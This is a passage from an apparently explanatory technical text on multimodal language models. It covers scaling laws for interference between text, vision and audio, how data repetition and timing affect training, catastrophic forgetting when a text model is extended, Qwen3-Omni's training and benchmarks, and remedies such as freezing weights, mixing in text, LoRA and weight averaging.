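One example is the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), a multimodal language model adapted to move robot arms, navigate, play video games and operate computer interfaces. Its developers first trained it to imitate demonstrations, as DeepMind had done with Gato. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that this produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its mistakes, because the demonstrations were not varied enough. The developers then added reinforcement learning, so that the agent also learned from its own attempts.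 In a simulated test of finding and picking up objects, it succeeded 83 per cent of the time in scenes it had not seen before, beating a specialised network that had access to the simulator's exact record of where everything was. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new places, but picking up objects was not a new task for GEA.

New bodies are also difficult because the same action token can mean different movements on different machines. According to *OmniActor* (2025), GEA handles this with a single tokenizer for the continuous movements of many bodies. *Making Universal Policies Universal* instead uses a shared planner to generate the sequence of situations an agent should pass through, and a separate network for each body to work out the movements from one situation to the next. The planner still needs information about which agent it is planning for. In a simple grid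 world, for example, one agent could only go forward and turn left or right, while another could step to any neighbouring square but turn only right, so a diagonal step that suited the second agent was impossible for the first.

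## Interference between text, images and audio in joint training

Researchers can't tell from Gato's weaker Atari scores how much its other tasks hurt its performance, because it also had less training on Atari than the specialised network. To measure interference, they have to control for how much data each model received in the tested modality, then look at the effect of everything else the model learned.

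Interference may have two causes. The first is limited capacity, because a network has a fixed number of weights, and those adjusted to predict images are less available for text. The second is that a training step on images may partly undo what the model has just learned from text, so it needs more text to reach the same level. A larger network should ease the first problem, and more text should make up for the second.

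### The scaling law for one modality

Researchers measure both effects by extending a formula that describes how the loss falls when a model learns a single modality:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. It is above zero because several words could reasonably follow "She opened the". The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers train many models, record their losses, and use a program to find the five constants that fit best.

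With an α of 0.34, a typical value for text, making a network ten times as large reduces the size term to 46 per cent of its original value. Another tenfold increase reduces it to 21 per cent of the original, while *E* stays the same.

### The competition barrier

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of how modalities interact in scaling laws. The researchers ran more than 250 experiments on models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters, using 5 to 100 billion tokens. The seven modalities were text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, computer code, and molecules written as strings of symbols.

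Code counts as a separate modality here because the researchers defined modalities using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. They treated two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on one had more than three times its usual perplexity on the other.

Separate trained networks first turned each picture into 1,024 tokens and each second of speech into 50. This step loses some information. When the researchers converted recordings to tokens and back, a speech recogniser's word error rate rose only from 2.04 to 2.34 per cent on one collection, but from 3.55 to 9.06 on another. A model may therefore fail to learn some things about speech because they were lost before its training began.

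After fitting the single-modality law to each kind of data, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models on seven pairs, with half the tokens from each modality. They described the results with a longer formula:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½ [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ / N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ

Half the bracketed term is the average loss of two separate models, one per modality. *Cᵢⱼ* is the most that joint training could reduce this loss through what the two modalities share. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as the network and the dataset grow. In a small model this added loss exceeds *Cᵢⱼ*, so joint training gives a higher average loss than separate training. The competition barrier is the point at which the added loss equals *Cᵢⱼ*, and beyond it joint training is better.

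Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted a scaling law to networks with at most 6.7 billion weights. For speech and text, the law predicted that reaching the barrier would take the least compute with a network of 28.35 billion weights trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They tested this with the nearest available design, which had 30 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens, and the joint model crossed the barrier. This meant that one network trained on both speech and text could do better on average than two networks of the same size trained on them separately.

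The test covered only one pair of modalities, though, and speech and text have an unusual amount in common. The barrier also concerns the average of two losses, so a joint model could cross it while getting slightly worse at text if it improved more at speech.

The training records provide some evidence that modalities compete for capacity. One model with 2.7 billion weights stopped improving on speech for about 15,000 steps, even though the overall average loss normally falls smoothly. Such pauses were rarer in larger models. Across pairs of modalities, their frequency correlated with αᵢⱼ, which describes the effect of model size, but not with βᵢⱼ, which describes the effect of data.

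### A separate law for each modality

An average loss across modalities doesn't show which one gets worse when another improves, so Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, predicted the loss on text, vision and audio separately. They ran 268 experiments on models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, using up to 150 billion tokens. The experiments took about 300,000 hours of processor time.

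Their networks used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several feedforward parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. In this study, every token went to one shared expert and to two of 16 others. Many recent multimodal models use mixture of experts, partly because it lets experts specialise in different modalities.

The vision data were pictures with captions, half with the picture first and half with the caption first. Half of the audio data was speech alone, and the rest combined speech with text. The law for a modality *m* is

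Lₘ = Eₘ + Aₘ / [N × exp(cₘ(1 − hₘ))]^αₘ + Bₘ / [Uₘ × φₘ × exp(Σ vₖ→ₘ hₖ)]^βₘ

Here *hₘ* is the modality's share of all training tokens, so 1 − *hₘ* is the share of everything else. The capacity coefficient *cₘ* determines how much of the network remains useful for *m*. If *cₘ* is negative, the network behaves as if it had fewer weights. *Uₘ* is the number of distinct tokens in modality *m*, and φₘ adjusts for repeating them. The transfer coefficient *vₖ→ₘ* measures how another modality *k* affects the value of those tokens, and the sum runs over all the other modalities. A negative coefficient means interference, and a positive one means positive transfer. If a model learns only one modality and sees each token once, the equation reduces to the original law.

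| Modality being learned | Capacity coefficient | Transfer from text | Transfer from vision | Transfer from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | n/a | −0.56 | +0.15 |
| Vision | −0.85 | −0.58 | n/a | +0.13 |
| Audio | −1.87 | −0.10 | −0.80 | n/a |

Vision harms audio more than any other modality harms another, but audio has little effect on vision. The two positive numbers in the last column are unreliable because they varied by more than their average when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law with one network size left out. The researchers treat audio as having no real effect on text or vision.

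Audio also loses the most capacity, and it is the modality for which adding weights is most worthwhile. Under the fitted laws, the best use of ten times the compute is about 4.2 times as many weights and 2.4 times as many tokens for audio, and about 3.2 times as many of each for text and vision.

### What the coefficients imply

Suppose a developer adds 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens. Vision then makes up 100 of every 1,100 tokens, or 9.1 per cent, and the transfer factor for text is

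exp(−0.558 × 0.0909) ≈ 0.951

The images reduce the effective number of text tokens from a trillion to about 950 billion, a loss of some 50 billion. (Khandelwal and colleagues get 50.7 billion with a simpler approximation.) Roughly one text token is effectively lost for every two vision tokens. The capacity factor is about 0.96, so on text the network also behaves as if it had lost 4 per cent of its weights.

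The effect on the loss is much smaller, because the exponents of about 0.34 reduce both changes. The size and data terms for text each rise by less than 2 per cent. In the largest model tested, the two terms together came to about 0.5, so an increase of that size would add less than 0.01 to a text loss of 2.43. Changing only the random seed made losses vary by up to 0.3 per cent, which is nearly as much. A trillion text tokens is also ten times as many as in any run used to fit the law.

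Capacity matters more when a modality has a small share of the data. At a 10 per cent share, 1 − *hₘ* is 0.9, and the capacity factor for audio is exp(−1.87 × 0.9), or about 0.19.

| Modality with a 10% share | Effective weights, as a share of the total | Network size needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | 1.5 times |
| Vision | 47% | 2.1 times |
| Audio | 19% | 5.4 times |

So a network with 100 billion weights that gets a tenth of its tokens from audio would learn audio as if it had 19 billion weights. The percentages do not describe how a single network is divided up, because each row is a different mixture. Khandelwal and colleagues found that all three modalities used practically the same experts in the same proportions. The capacity seems to be lost because the modalities share experts.

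Experts can, however, specialise when there are more of them and each is smaller. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 256 smaller experts. Most specialised in text, and the later layers had more vision and mixed experts. Such a network might lose less capacity to sharing between modalities.

### How well the two causes can be separated

Khandelwal and colleagues checked each part of their law by removing it and refitting the rest. Removing the capacity factor raised the typical error by 38 per cent and the worst error from 2.2 to 5.2 per cent. Removing the transfer factor did not raise the typical error, and raised the worst error only to 2.6 per cent. So there is good evidence that other modalities interfere, but much weaker evidence that they do so by making data less useful rather than by taking up capacity.

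A change in one kind of coefficient can also make up for a change in the other, so the total damage is better established than its division between the two causes. When the researchers left out the largest network, the transfer coefficient from vision to text weakened from −0.56 to −0.28, while the capacity coefficient for text strengthened from −0.46 to −0.71. With those values, the 100 billion vision tokens in the first example would cancel about 25 billion text tokens instead of 50 billion, and the network would seem to lose 6 per cent of its weights instead of 4.

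#### Pictures or captions

It is also uncertain whether the pictures themselves harm performance on text. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens, and others on the same amount of text plus an equal number of tokens of other material. Adding video without words slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned pictures worsened it. The researchers suspect that the captions caused the harm because they are worded differently from web pages. Collections whose captions differed most from web text tended to do more harm. Khandelwal and colleagues' vision data consisted of captioned pictures, so the captions may account for part of their −0.56.

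*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers combined 50 billion tokens of text with 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions, and varied only the kind of image.

| Images added to the same text | Change in text perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.21 |
| Random noise | −0.18 |
| Video | +0.05 |
| Photographs | +0.08 |

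The researchers conclude that simple images help text, while complex ones compete with it for capacity. The harm from photographs fits that account, though it is small and comes from a single random seed. The benefit from plain backgrounds is harder to explain. A blank blue square contains no information about language, so the gain probably comes from some effect on the training process. Competition also depended on the architecture. It fell when text and images had separate feedforward layers but shared the attention layers. Tong and colleagues' networks had this separation too, which may be one reason vision did so little harm to text in their tests.

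A third study found almost no harm when the amount of text was held constant. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained mixture-of-experts networks of six sizes on 250 billion text tokens, with up to 75 billion image tokens added. The average score on 16 text tests hardly changed. The models trained with images did better on written puzzles about mazes and maps, and the gap widened as the networks grew. This is positive transfer, since the puzzles contained no pictures.

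Wu and colleagues also estimated how much extra computing a joint model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. The estimates are 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 per cent when there are 10, 20 and 30 per cent as many image tokens as text tokens. Adding those images to an otherwise unchanged training run would take 10, 20 and 30 per cent more computing. The joint models therefore needed slightly less computing for text than the text-only model did, and all of the extra computing was for processing images. These figures come from fitted curves that allow the network size to change, so a given model may not recover its text loss. But they point in the opposite direction from Khandelwal and colleagues' negative coefficients.

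The effect of vision on text, whether positive or negative, looks small when a model learns both from the start and still gets plenty of text. Nobody has tested audio nearly as thoroughly, and the only estimate of its large losses comes from Khandelwal and colleagues.

### Recognising pictures and drawing them

The coefficient of −0.58 for text's effect on vision combines two opposite results. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated the vision data by use, the coefficient was +0.40 for image understanding and −0.72 for image generation. In a mixture that is 80 per cent text, these values make each vision token worth 38 per cent more for understanding and 44 per cent less for generation.

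The researchers measured understanding by how well a model predicted the caption from the picture, and generation by how well it predicted the picture's tokens from the caption. A caption is text, so a model trained on more text should predict it better even if it learns nothing more about pictures. The positive coefficient is therefore good evidence that text training helps a model describe images, but weaker evidence that it helps the model recognize what is in them.

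Tong and colleagues found that text helped image generation as well, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports the same result. The models in both studies generate an image by gradually removing noise from the whole picture, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues' models choose image tokens one at a time. The models also differed in how much of the network was shared between text and images. No experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

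Understanding and generation can be surprisingly separate even within one model. In another experiment, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models on simple computer-drawn scenes and removed a single concept, such as the colour yellow, from either the understanding task or the generation task. A model that had learned to draw yellow objects, but had never seen the colour mentioned in captions or questions, did no better at questions about yellow than a model that had never seen it at all.

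The researchers then fine-tuned both models on data that included yellow in every task. The model that had already drawn yellow objects learned to answer the questions faster. Across the colours and shapes tested, models with this kind of drawing experience averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher accuracy during the training. This is clear evidence of latent ability, because the comparison model received the same extra training and differed only in what it had seen before. Having answered questions about a colour hardly helped a model learn to draw it.

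### The limits of repeating data

Developers usually have much less audio and captioned imagery than text, and may show a model the same examples several times. Khandelwal and colleagues measured what this is worth. If a model sees its data *r* times, the repetition factor is

φ = 1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1) / R))

*R* is the most that repeating data can add, measured in passes over fresh data. Its fitted value was 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio. Counting the first pass, a set of images can therefore be worth at most 2 passes over fresh images, and a set of recordings at most 2.76 passes over fresh recordings, however often the model sees them.

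| Pass over the same data | Value for vision | Value for audio |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 63% | 76% |
| Third | 23% | 43% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% |

Training five times on the same 5 billion vision tokens gave no lower loss than training once on 15 billion distinct tokens, although the five passes processed two-thirds more tokens in total. The researchers conclude that repeating vision or audio data more than twice is rarely worth the computation.

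Their planning example shows how much that advice depends on what other data is available. They imagine a developer with enough compute to train on 15 trillion tokens, who has 15 trillion tokens of text, one trillion of vision and half a trillion of audio. If the three modalities matter equally, the best mix under the law uses only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens, repeats the vision data 2.6 times and repeats the audio 5.3 times. Late passes over the same recordings add little, but when there is no fresh audio left, they can still help more than additional text.

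Earlier work found that models could train on the same text about four times with little harm. The lower limits for vision and audio may be due more to the networks than to the data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts networks deteriorate faster than ordinary ones when text is repeated, and that the effect grows with the total number of weights. With strong regularisation, which hides parts of the data during training to discourage memorising, the mixture-of-experts networks did better than ordinary ones even after more than 64 repetitions. Similar methods might raise the limits for vision and audio.

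### When images and audio arrive late

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted their law to models that all learned their modalities together from the start. To test it on other models, they took a network with 8.3 billion weights that had already learned from 100 billion tokens of text, and trained it further on two mixtures. They also trained a larger network, with 12.6 billion weights, from scratch. The table compares the losses the law predicted with those they measured.

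| Run | Text: predicted / measured | Vision: predicted / measured | Audio: predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: 185B text, 7.5B vision, 7.5B audio | 2.49 / 2.43 | 6.42 / 6.42 | 5.15 / 5.26 |
| Continued: 40B text, 5B vision, 5B audio | 2.56 / 2.59 | 6.60 / 6.49 | 5.30 / 5.31 |
| Continued: 10B text, 20B vision, 20B audio | 2.60 / 2.78 | 6.22 / 6.22 | 5.02 / 5.02 |

Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 per cent. The exception was text in the last run, where the measured loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 16 instead of the predicted 13. In both continued runs, the text loss jumped when the new data arrived. It settled again in the run with 40 billion tokens of text, but not in the run with 10 billion. Khandelwal and colleagues think longer training would have brought it down.

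The law could not have predicted this jump because it uses only the total number of text tokens a model was trained on, not when it was trained on them. It therefore cannot represent a model that learned something and then partly forgot it. Such forgetting matters most to anyone who argues that an existing language model could handle images after more training, though some developers say their released models have avoided it.

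Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, studied the effect of timing by introducing captioned pictures at different points in training. They gave every model the same total amount of text and captioned pictures, 56 billion tokens in all, so the later the pictures were introduced, the larger their share of the remaining training had to be.

| Share of captioned pictures once introduced | Text loss, 300 million weights | Text loss, 1 billion weights |
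|---|---|---|
| 45% (from the start) | 3.41 | 3.03 |
| 63% | 3.46 | 3.08 |
| 78% | 3.53 | 3.16 |
| 100% | 6.31 | 5.85 |

The text loss rose only modestly as long as some text remained in the mixture, but rose sharply when none did. The larger network was better at text throughout, but introducing images late hurt its text performance about as much as it hurt the smaller network's. In further tests on networks with up to 3.5 billion weights, Liew and colleagues again found that this harm hardly changed with size. Introducing images late lowered the loss on captioned images but didn't consistently improve scores on vision tests.

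### Whether enough scale would remove interference

In Khandelwal and colleagues' law, enough weights and distinct data can always overcome interference. The capacity and transfer factors are fixed positive numbers for a given mixture, so as the number of weights and the amount of distinct data grow without limit, the second and third terms shrink towards zero. The loss then approaches *Eₘ*, as it would in a model that learned only modality *m*. Interference increases the weights or data needed to reach a given loss, such as the 5.4 times more weights for audio in the earlier example, but does not change the irreducible loss.

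This result follows from the formula the researchers chose, in which no other modality can affect *Eₘ*, so it is not a discovery about neural networks. They argue that, with unlimited capacity and unlimited data in the modality of interest, other modalities should make no difference. The assumption is reasonable, since a network of unlimited size would have room for a separate specialized subnetwork for each modality, but their experiments do not test it. The fitted irreducible loss for text is 1.91, well below the 2.43 of their largest model, and the estimate rises to 2.20 when the fit uses only the two smallest networks.

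Other researchers chose formulas that lead to different conclusions. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' law, the harm from competition also disappears with scale, but the benefit *Cᵢⱼ* remains, so a large enough joint model ends up better on average than separate models. Liew and colleagues' law adds a penalty to the text loss that levels off during training and does not shrink as the network grows. For a mixture with 45 per cent captioned pictures, their coefficients make this penalty about 0.06. Each formula fits its own experiments well, but at unlimited scale the earlier one implies no effect, Aghajanyan and colleagues' implies a benefit, and Liew and colleagues' implies a lasting harm.

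Khandelwal and colleagues are cautious about applying their numbers elsewhere. Their largest test model used 3.8 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 200 billion tokens. They leave it to future work to check models that use far more than 10 billion weights per token or train on more than a trillion tokens, although their own planning example goes well beyond both limits. They also expect the coefficients to change with the quality of the data, the design of the experts and the training objective.

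The choice of tokenizer also affects the law's coefficients, because the law measures each modality's share in tokens. The tokenizer used here turns an hour of audio into 144,000 tokens. One that produced twice as many would double the audio count without adding any recordings, so the same mixture of material would need different coefficients. The researchers therefore offer the law as a method that developers can fit to their own models, though they expect the ranking of mixtures to carry over better than the exact numbers.

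## Adding images and sound to an existing language model

Most of the networks in those experiments learned text and pictures together from the start. Developers more often begin with a finished language model and extend it. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the strategy behind almost all existing multimodal models. A defender usually has this strategy in mind too when claiming that an existing model could handle pictures with more training.

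### Encoder, adapter and language model

An encoder turns a photograph or recording into vectors, as in the experiments with MetaCLIP and Whisper. A small connecting layer, called an adapter or projector, then converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. The simplest adapter works like the table *E* for the bicycle photograph, but it multiplies the encoder's vectors instead of raw pixel values. The software places the converted vectors in the sequence beside the words of the user's question. Engineers train the combined system to predict the captions of pictures. This training can adjust only the adapter, or the encoder as well, or the language model too.

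If the language model's weights stay fixed, it can't lose any skill with text. A typed question bypasses the encoder and the adapter, so the model gives every possible next token exactly the same probability as before. The risk begins when engineers let its own weights change. Each training step moves them a small distance η against the gradient, the direction in which the caption loss rises fastest. The effect on the text loss is roughly

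change in text loss ≈ −η (g_text · g_caption)

where the two *g*s are the gradients of the text loss and the caption loss. If they point in similar directions, learning captions also improves text. If they point in opposing directions, the text loss rises, and the caption loss gives no sign of the damage. Suppose a model had only two weights, a text gradient of (1, 2) and a caption gradient of (3, −2). The product is 3 − 4 = −1, so the step raises the text loss by η.

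### What earlier image-trained models forgot

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of old skills during new training. Zhu and colleagues looked for it by giving text-only tests to several language models and to the multimodal models built from them.

| Written test (%) | Qwen2-7B, text only | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-72B, text only | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 35.1 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
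| Following instructions (IFEval) | 58.2 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.0 | 49.8 | 14.6 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Programming, one attempt | 54.2 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 47.7 |
| Programming, ten attempts | 93.4 | 92.1 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 96.7 |

Knowledge improved, while mathematics and instruction-following got worse. The last two rows suggest that Qwen2-VL could still program. The smaller version's success rate on the first attempt fell by almost 17 points, but with ten attempts it solved nearly as many problems as before. The skill had become less reliable, the reverse of what reinforcement learning does to a base model. LLaVA-OneVision's zeros are harder to interpret, because a model that always writes its answers in the wrong format would also score zero.

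Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models suffer less because they have spare weights to absorb the new training. The mathematics scores fit this, since the loss halved from about ten points to five. But the loss in following instructions nearly doubled, from 9.6 points to 18.5.

The pattern also varied between model families. The mathematics score of LLaVA-1.5, an influential early image model built on the language model Vicuna, rose from 6.1 to 19.6 per cent. But attempts to trick it into harmful answers also succeeded more often, rising from 24.6 to 44.4 per cent. Some forgetting may be temporary. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), models learned five skills in turn, including counting and telling the time, and some of the general ability that seemed lost after one stage came back in a later one.

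### The parts and training of Qwen3-Omni

In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Omni, which accepts text, pictures, sound and video and answers in text or speech. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) presents it as the first such model to perform no worse than single-modality models.

| Part | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Turns pictures and video frames into vectors | 540 million |
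| Audio encoder | Turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into one vector | 650 million |
| Thinker | Takes in all the vectors and writes text | 30 billion, about 3 billion in use per token |
| Talker | Produces speech tokens | 3 billion, about 0.3 billion in use per token |
| Two small output modules | Add acoustic detail and produce the sound wave | 280 million |

The Thinker is the extended language model. If the helpline caller takes two seconds to say "No, I'm fine, really", the Thinker receives 25 vectors instead of a transcript. These could carry the tremor in her voice, but whether they do depends on the audio encoder. It was trained on 20 million hours of recordings, but 90 per cent of this training was in transcribing speech, and only the rest required any other kind of understanding.

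In the first of three pretraining stages, the team started with the weights of Qwen3, a text model, and held them fixed while training first the adapters and then the encoders. The team had trained adapters and encoders together at this point for earlier Qwen models, but stopped because an encoder might learn to compensate for the frozen language model's limitations, making its own perception worse.

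In the second stage the team trained all the weights, which put Qwen3's existing skills at risk. They used a little over two trillion tokens: 0.82 trillion of images, 0.77 trillion of audio, 0.57 trillion of text (a quarter of the total) and about 0.1 trillion of video. The third stage used longer sequences, with more long recordings and videos.

The team then trained the Thinker to follow instructions, partly through distillation, in which it learned to match the output probabilities of larger Qwen3 text models. This may have helped preserve its written skills.

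### The comparison behind the claim of no loss

To test for interference, the Qwen team trained three models of the same size: a text model, a vision-language model and an "Omni" model that also learned from audio. The Omni model had the same text and vision data as the other two. The team also matched the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through each modality's data.

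The Omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 written tests, lower on five and the same on one. It scored higher than the vision-language model on nine of 12 tests with pictures or video, and lower on three. The table shows the two largest gains and the two largest losses in each group.

| Test | Single-modality baseline | Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 69.70 | 73.96 |
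| Predicting a program's output (CRUX-O) | 66.94 | 69.06 |
| Programming in several languages (MultiPL-E) | 65.75 | 64.79 |
| Regional knowledge in many languages (INCLUDE) | 65.17 | 64.73 |
| Long videos (LVBench) | 48.61 | 51.07 |
| General questions about pictures (MMStar) | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| Short videos (MVBench) | 71.87 | 69.50 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 73.98 | 71.89 |

The written scores rose by 0.7 points on average, or 0.4 without EvalPlus. Scores on two programming tests moved in opposite directions, as did scores on two video tests, so much of the variation is probably due to chance or peculiar to each test. The team concludes that adding images and sound neither harmed language ability nor measurably improved it.

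This is good evidence against a large loss, but only for one size of model. The team judged it too expensive to test a full range of sizes. It gives one score per model and doesn't measure how much scores would vary across repeated runs. It also reports that text substantially improves performance on audio, but the published comparison has no audio-only model to support this.

The timing of the training matters more for the dispute about latent ability. The team attributes the result to mixing modalities "during the early stage of text pretraining". A model trained on images that early is closer to the jointly trained networks of the previous section than to a finished text model extended later. The comparison therefore supports the claim that one network can learn all modalities together without loss, but it is weaker evidence that a finished network will keep its skills when engineers add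 new modalities.

### The released models and their successors

The comparison also covered the models only before they were trained to follow instructions. The versions that people use did worse on written tests than their text-only counterparts. The table compares these versions with two successors, from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). The averages are simple means of the published scores.

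| Omni model | Comparison model | Written tests higher / lower / equal | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Instruct | 1 / 10 / 0 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking | Qwen3-30B Thinking | 1 / 11 / 0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus Instruct | 1 / 12 / 1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash | 6 / 3 / 0 | +0.3 |

The Qwen team describes the first three models as "on par" with their counterparts. That is fair for some tests, but Qwen3-Omni Instruct scored 76 per cent on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 90 for its text counterpart, and the Thinking version scored 73.7 on competition mathematics, compared with 85.0. The later instruction training may be responsible, since the controlled comparison found no such loss, but anyone who replaced the text model with the omni model would still have noticed the difference.

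The apparent improvement from one generation to the next is encouraging, but the comparisons also differ in what they test and how the models were trained. Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash already accept pictures, so the last two rows mainly test the addition of sound. Text rose from about a fifth of the main pretraining data for Qwen3.5-Omni to about two-fifths for Qwen3.8-Omni. For the newest model, the team also trained separate specialists in areas such as coding, vision and audio, then used their answers to train a single model, partly to reduce interference.

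Outside tests of the first generation also indicate that the released model lost some ability. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Dataconomy's *Qwen3 Omni 30B A3B Instruct* gives the omni model's score as 11, and Dataconomy's *Qwen3 30B A3B 2507 Instruct* gives the text-only model's as 15, though the two pages are dated two weeks apart. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* gives that successor's score as 20, without a matching text model for comparison.

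Small differences between separately run tests mean little. In *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on which objects appear in pictures. It scored 88.4 with the usual prompt and zero with a more general one, because the scoring program required answers in a particular form. When a small language model graded the answers instead, the scores were 88.4 and 87.1.

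### Whether old skills work through the new input

A language model extended to handle speech may keep its old skills but use them less well on spoken questions than on typed ones. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni answered 76.2 per cent of questions correctly when they were typed and 71.3 per cent when they were spoken. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) found that the 7-billion-weight version's average gap between text and speech grew from 3.1 to 19.7 per cent when the questions required more reasoning.

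More training can narrow this gap without harming performance on text. The method in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap* raised Qwen2.5-Omni's scores to 76.8 per cent on spoken questions and 78.6 per cent on written ones. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen team had the model answer a written question, then trained it to give the same answer when it heard the question. The model itself had produced the better, written-question answers, so the training clearly made an existing ability available through another input.

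Text alone can also improve reasoning about sound and video. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved by an average of two points more from written reasoning exercises than from full audio-visual training. But the written exercises weakened its perception, so training on text can also cause forgetting.

Changing only how Qwen3-Omni answers has achieved less. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a method in which a model first works out what it perceives and then draws its conclusion. The method raised Qwen3-Omni's score on OmniBench, a test that combines pictures and sound, from 51.6 to 52.6 per cent.

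### Three ways to protect old skills

Engineers can freeze the language model, keep training it on text, or reserve separate weights for the new modality.

| Remedy | What protects the old skills | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The language model's weights never change | The encoder and adapter must do all the adapting |
| Mixing in text | Every step also corrects errors on text | Computing spent on what the model already knew |
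| Separate weights | Training on pictures changes only the weights reserved for them | A larger and more complicated model |

#### Freezing the language model

Freezing a language model guarantees that it keeps its text ability, but can limit how well it handles a new modality. Zhu and colleagues compared NExT-GPT, which keeps its language model frozen, with LLaVA-NeXT, an image specialist. Both started from the same language model. NExT-GPT answered 66.7 per cent of questions correctly on VQAv2, a standard image test, after training on 4.5 million examples, while LLaVA-NeXT reached 81.8 per cent with 1.3 million. The gap can't all be due to freezing, because NExT-GPT also had to learn video and sound. On one video test, NExT-GPT beat a video specialist by 61.4 per cent to 59.2.

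#### Mixing text back into training

Adding text to the training data changes the arithmetic of each step. If text and captions count equally, the effect becomes

change in text loss ≈ −η (g_text · g_caption + |g_text|²)

The squared term is always positive, so it pushes the text loss down. In the example with two weights, it equals 5, so the step now lowers the text loss by 4η instead of raising it by η.

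Keeping a modest amount of text in the later training data can prevent most of the damage. In the timing experiment by Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 22 per cent was enough. However, the text has to exercise the skills at risk, and mixing doesn't always work. *Actions as Language* (2025) cites π0.5, a robot-control model that did poorly on most tests of answering questions about pictures, even though its developers had mixed in other data.

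The original language model can also act as a teacher. *LinguDistill* (2026) used it to supervise its image-trained successor on examples that depended heavily on language. The successor recovered the lost language performance and performed similarly to an ordinarily fine-tuned model on visual tasks. The developers discarded the teacher after training, so it added no overhead to running the finished model.

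#### Giving modalities separate weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method used earlier on GPT-2, stores what a model learns in small added matrices. *Actions as Language* credits LoRA with most of the protection against forgetting when a vision-language model learned to control a robot. If engineers keep the added matrices separate, they can also remove them and restore the original model exactly.

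While the matrices are in use, though, they affect text as well as pictures. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, used LoRA on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that answers questions about images and also draws them. One round of training left untrained abilities largely intact. After three rounds in a row, the model had lost what it learned one round earlier, and its perplexity on general text was 10 to 100 times that of the original. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth did not prevent this collapse. The researchers traced the collapse to the training objective, which constrained only the output layer for the modality being trained. Constraining the other output layer as well removed the damage to untrained abilities without reducing what the model learned.

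Stronger separation sends each kind of token through its own weights. Text and images competed less when they had separate feedforward layers, as the previous section described. Qwen3-Omni applies the same idea to output by giving its Talker three billion weights of its own for producing speech, so the Thinker doesn't have to learn that task. But separation can also prevent knowledge learned in one modality from helping in another. When Colasurdo and colleagues taught Janus-Pro some Welsh through text, the gap between how well it generated images from English and from Welsh requests narrowed by only 3 per cent.

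#### Averaging the weights afterwards

Engineers can also repair some of the damage after training. Zhu and colleagues took a weighted average of the original Qwen2 model and three models that others had extended to images or video:

θ = α₀θ₀ + (1 − α₀) Σ αᵢθᵢ

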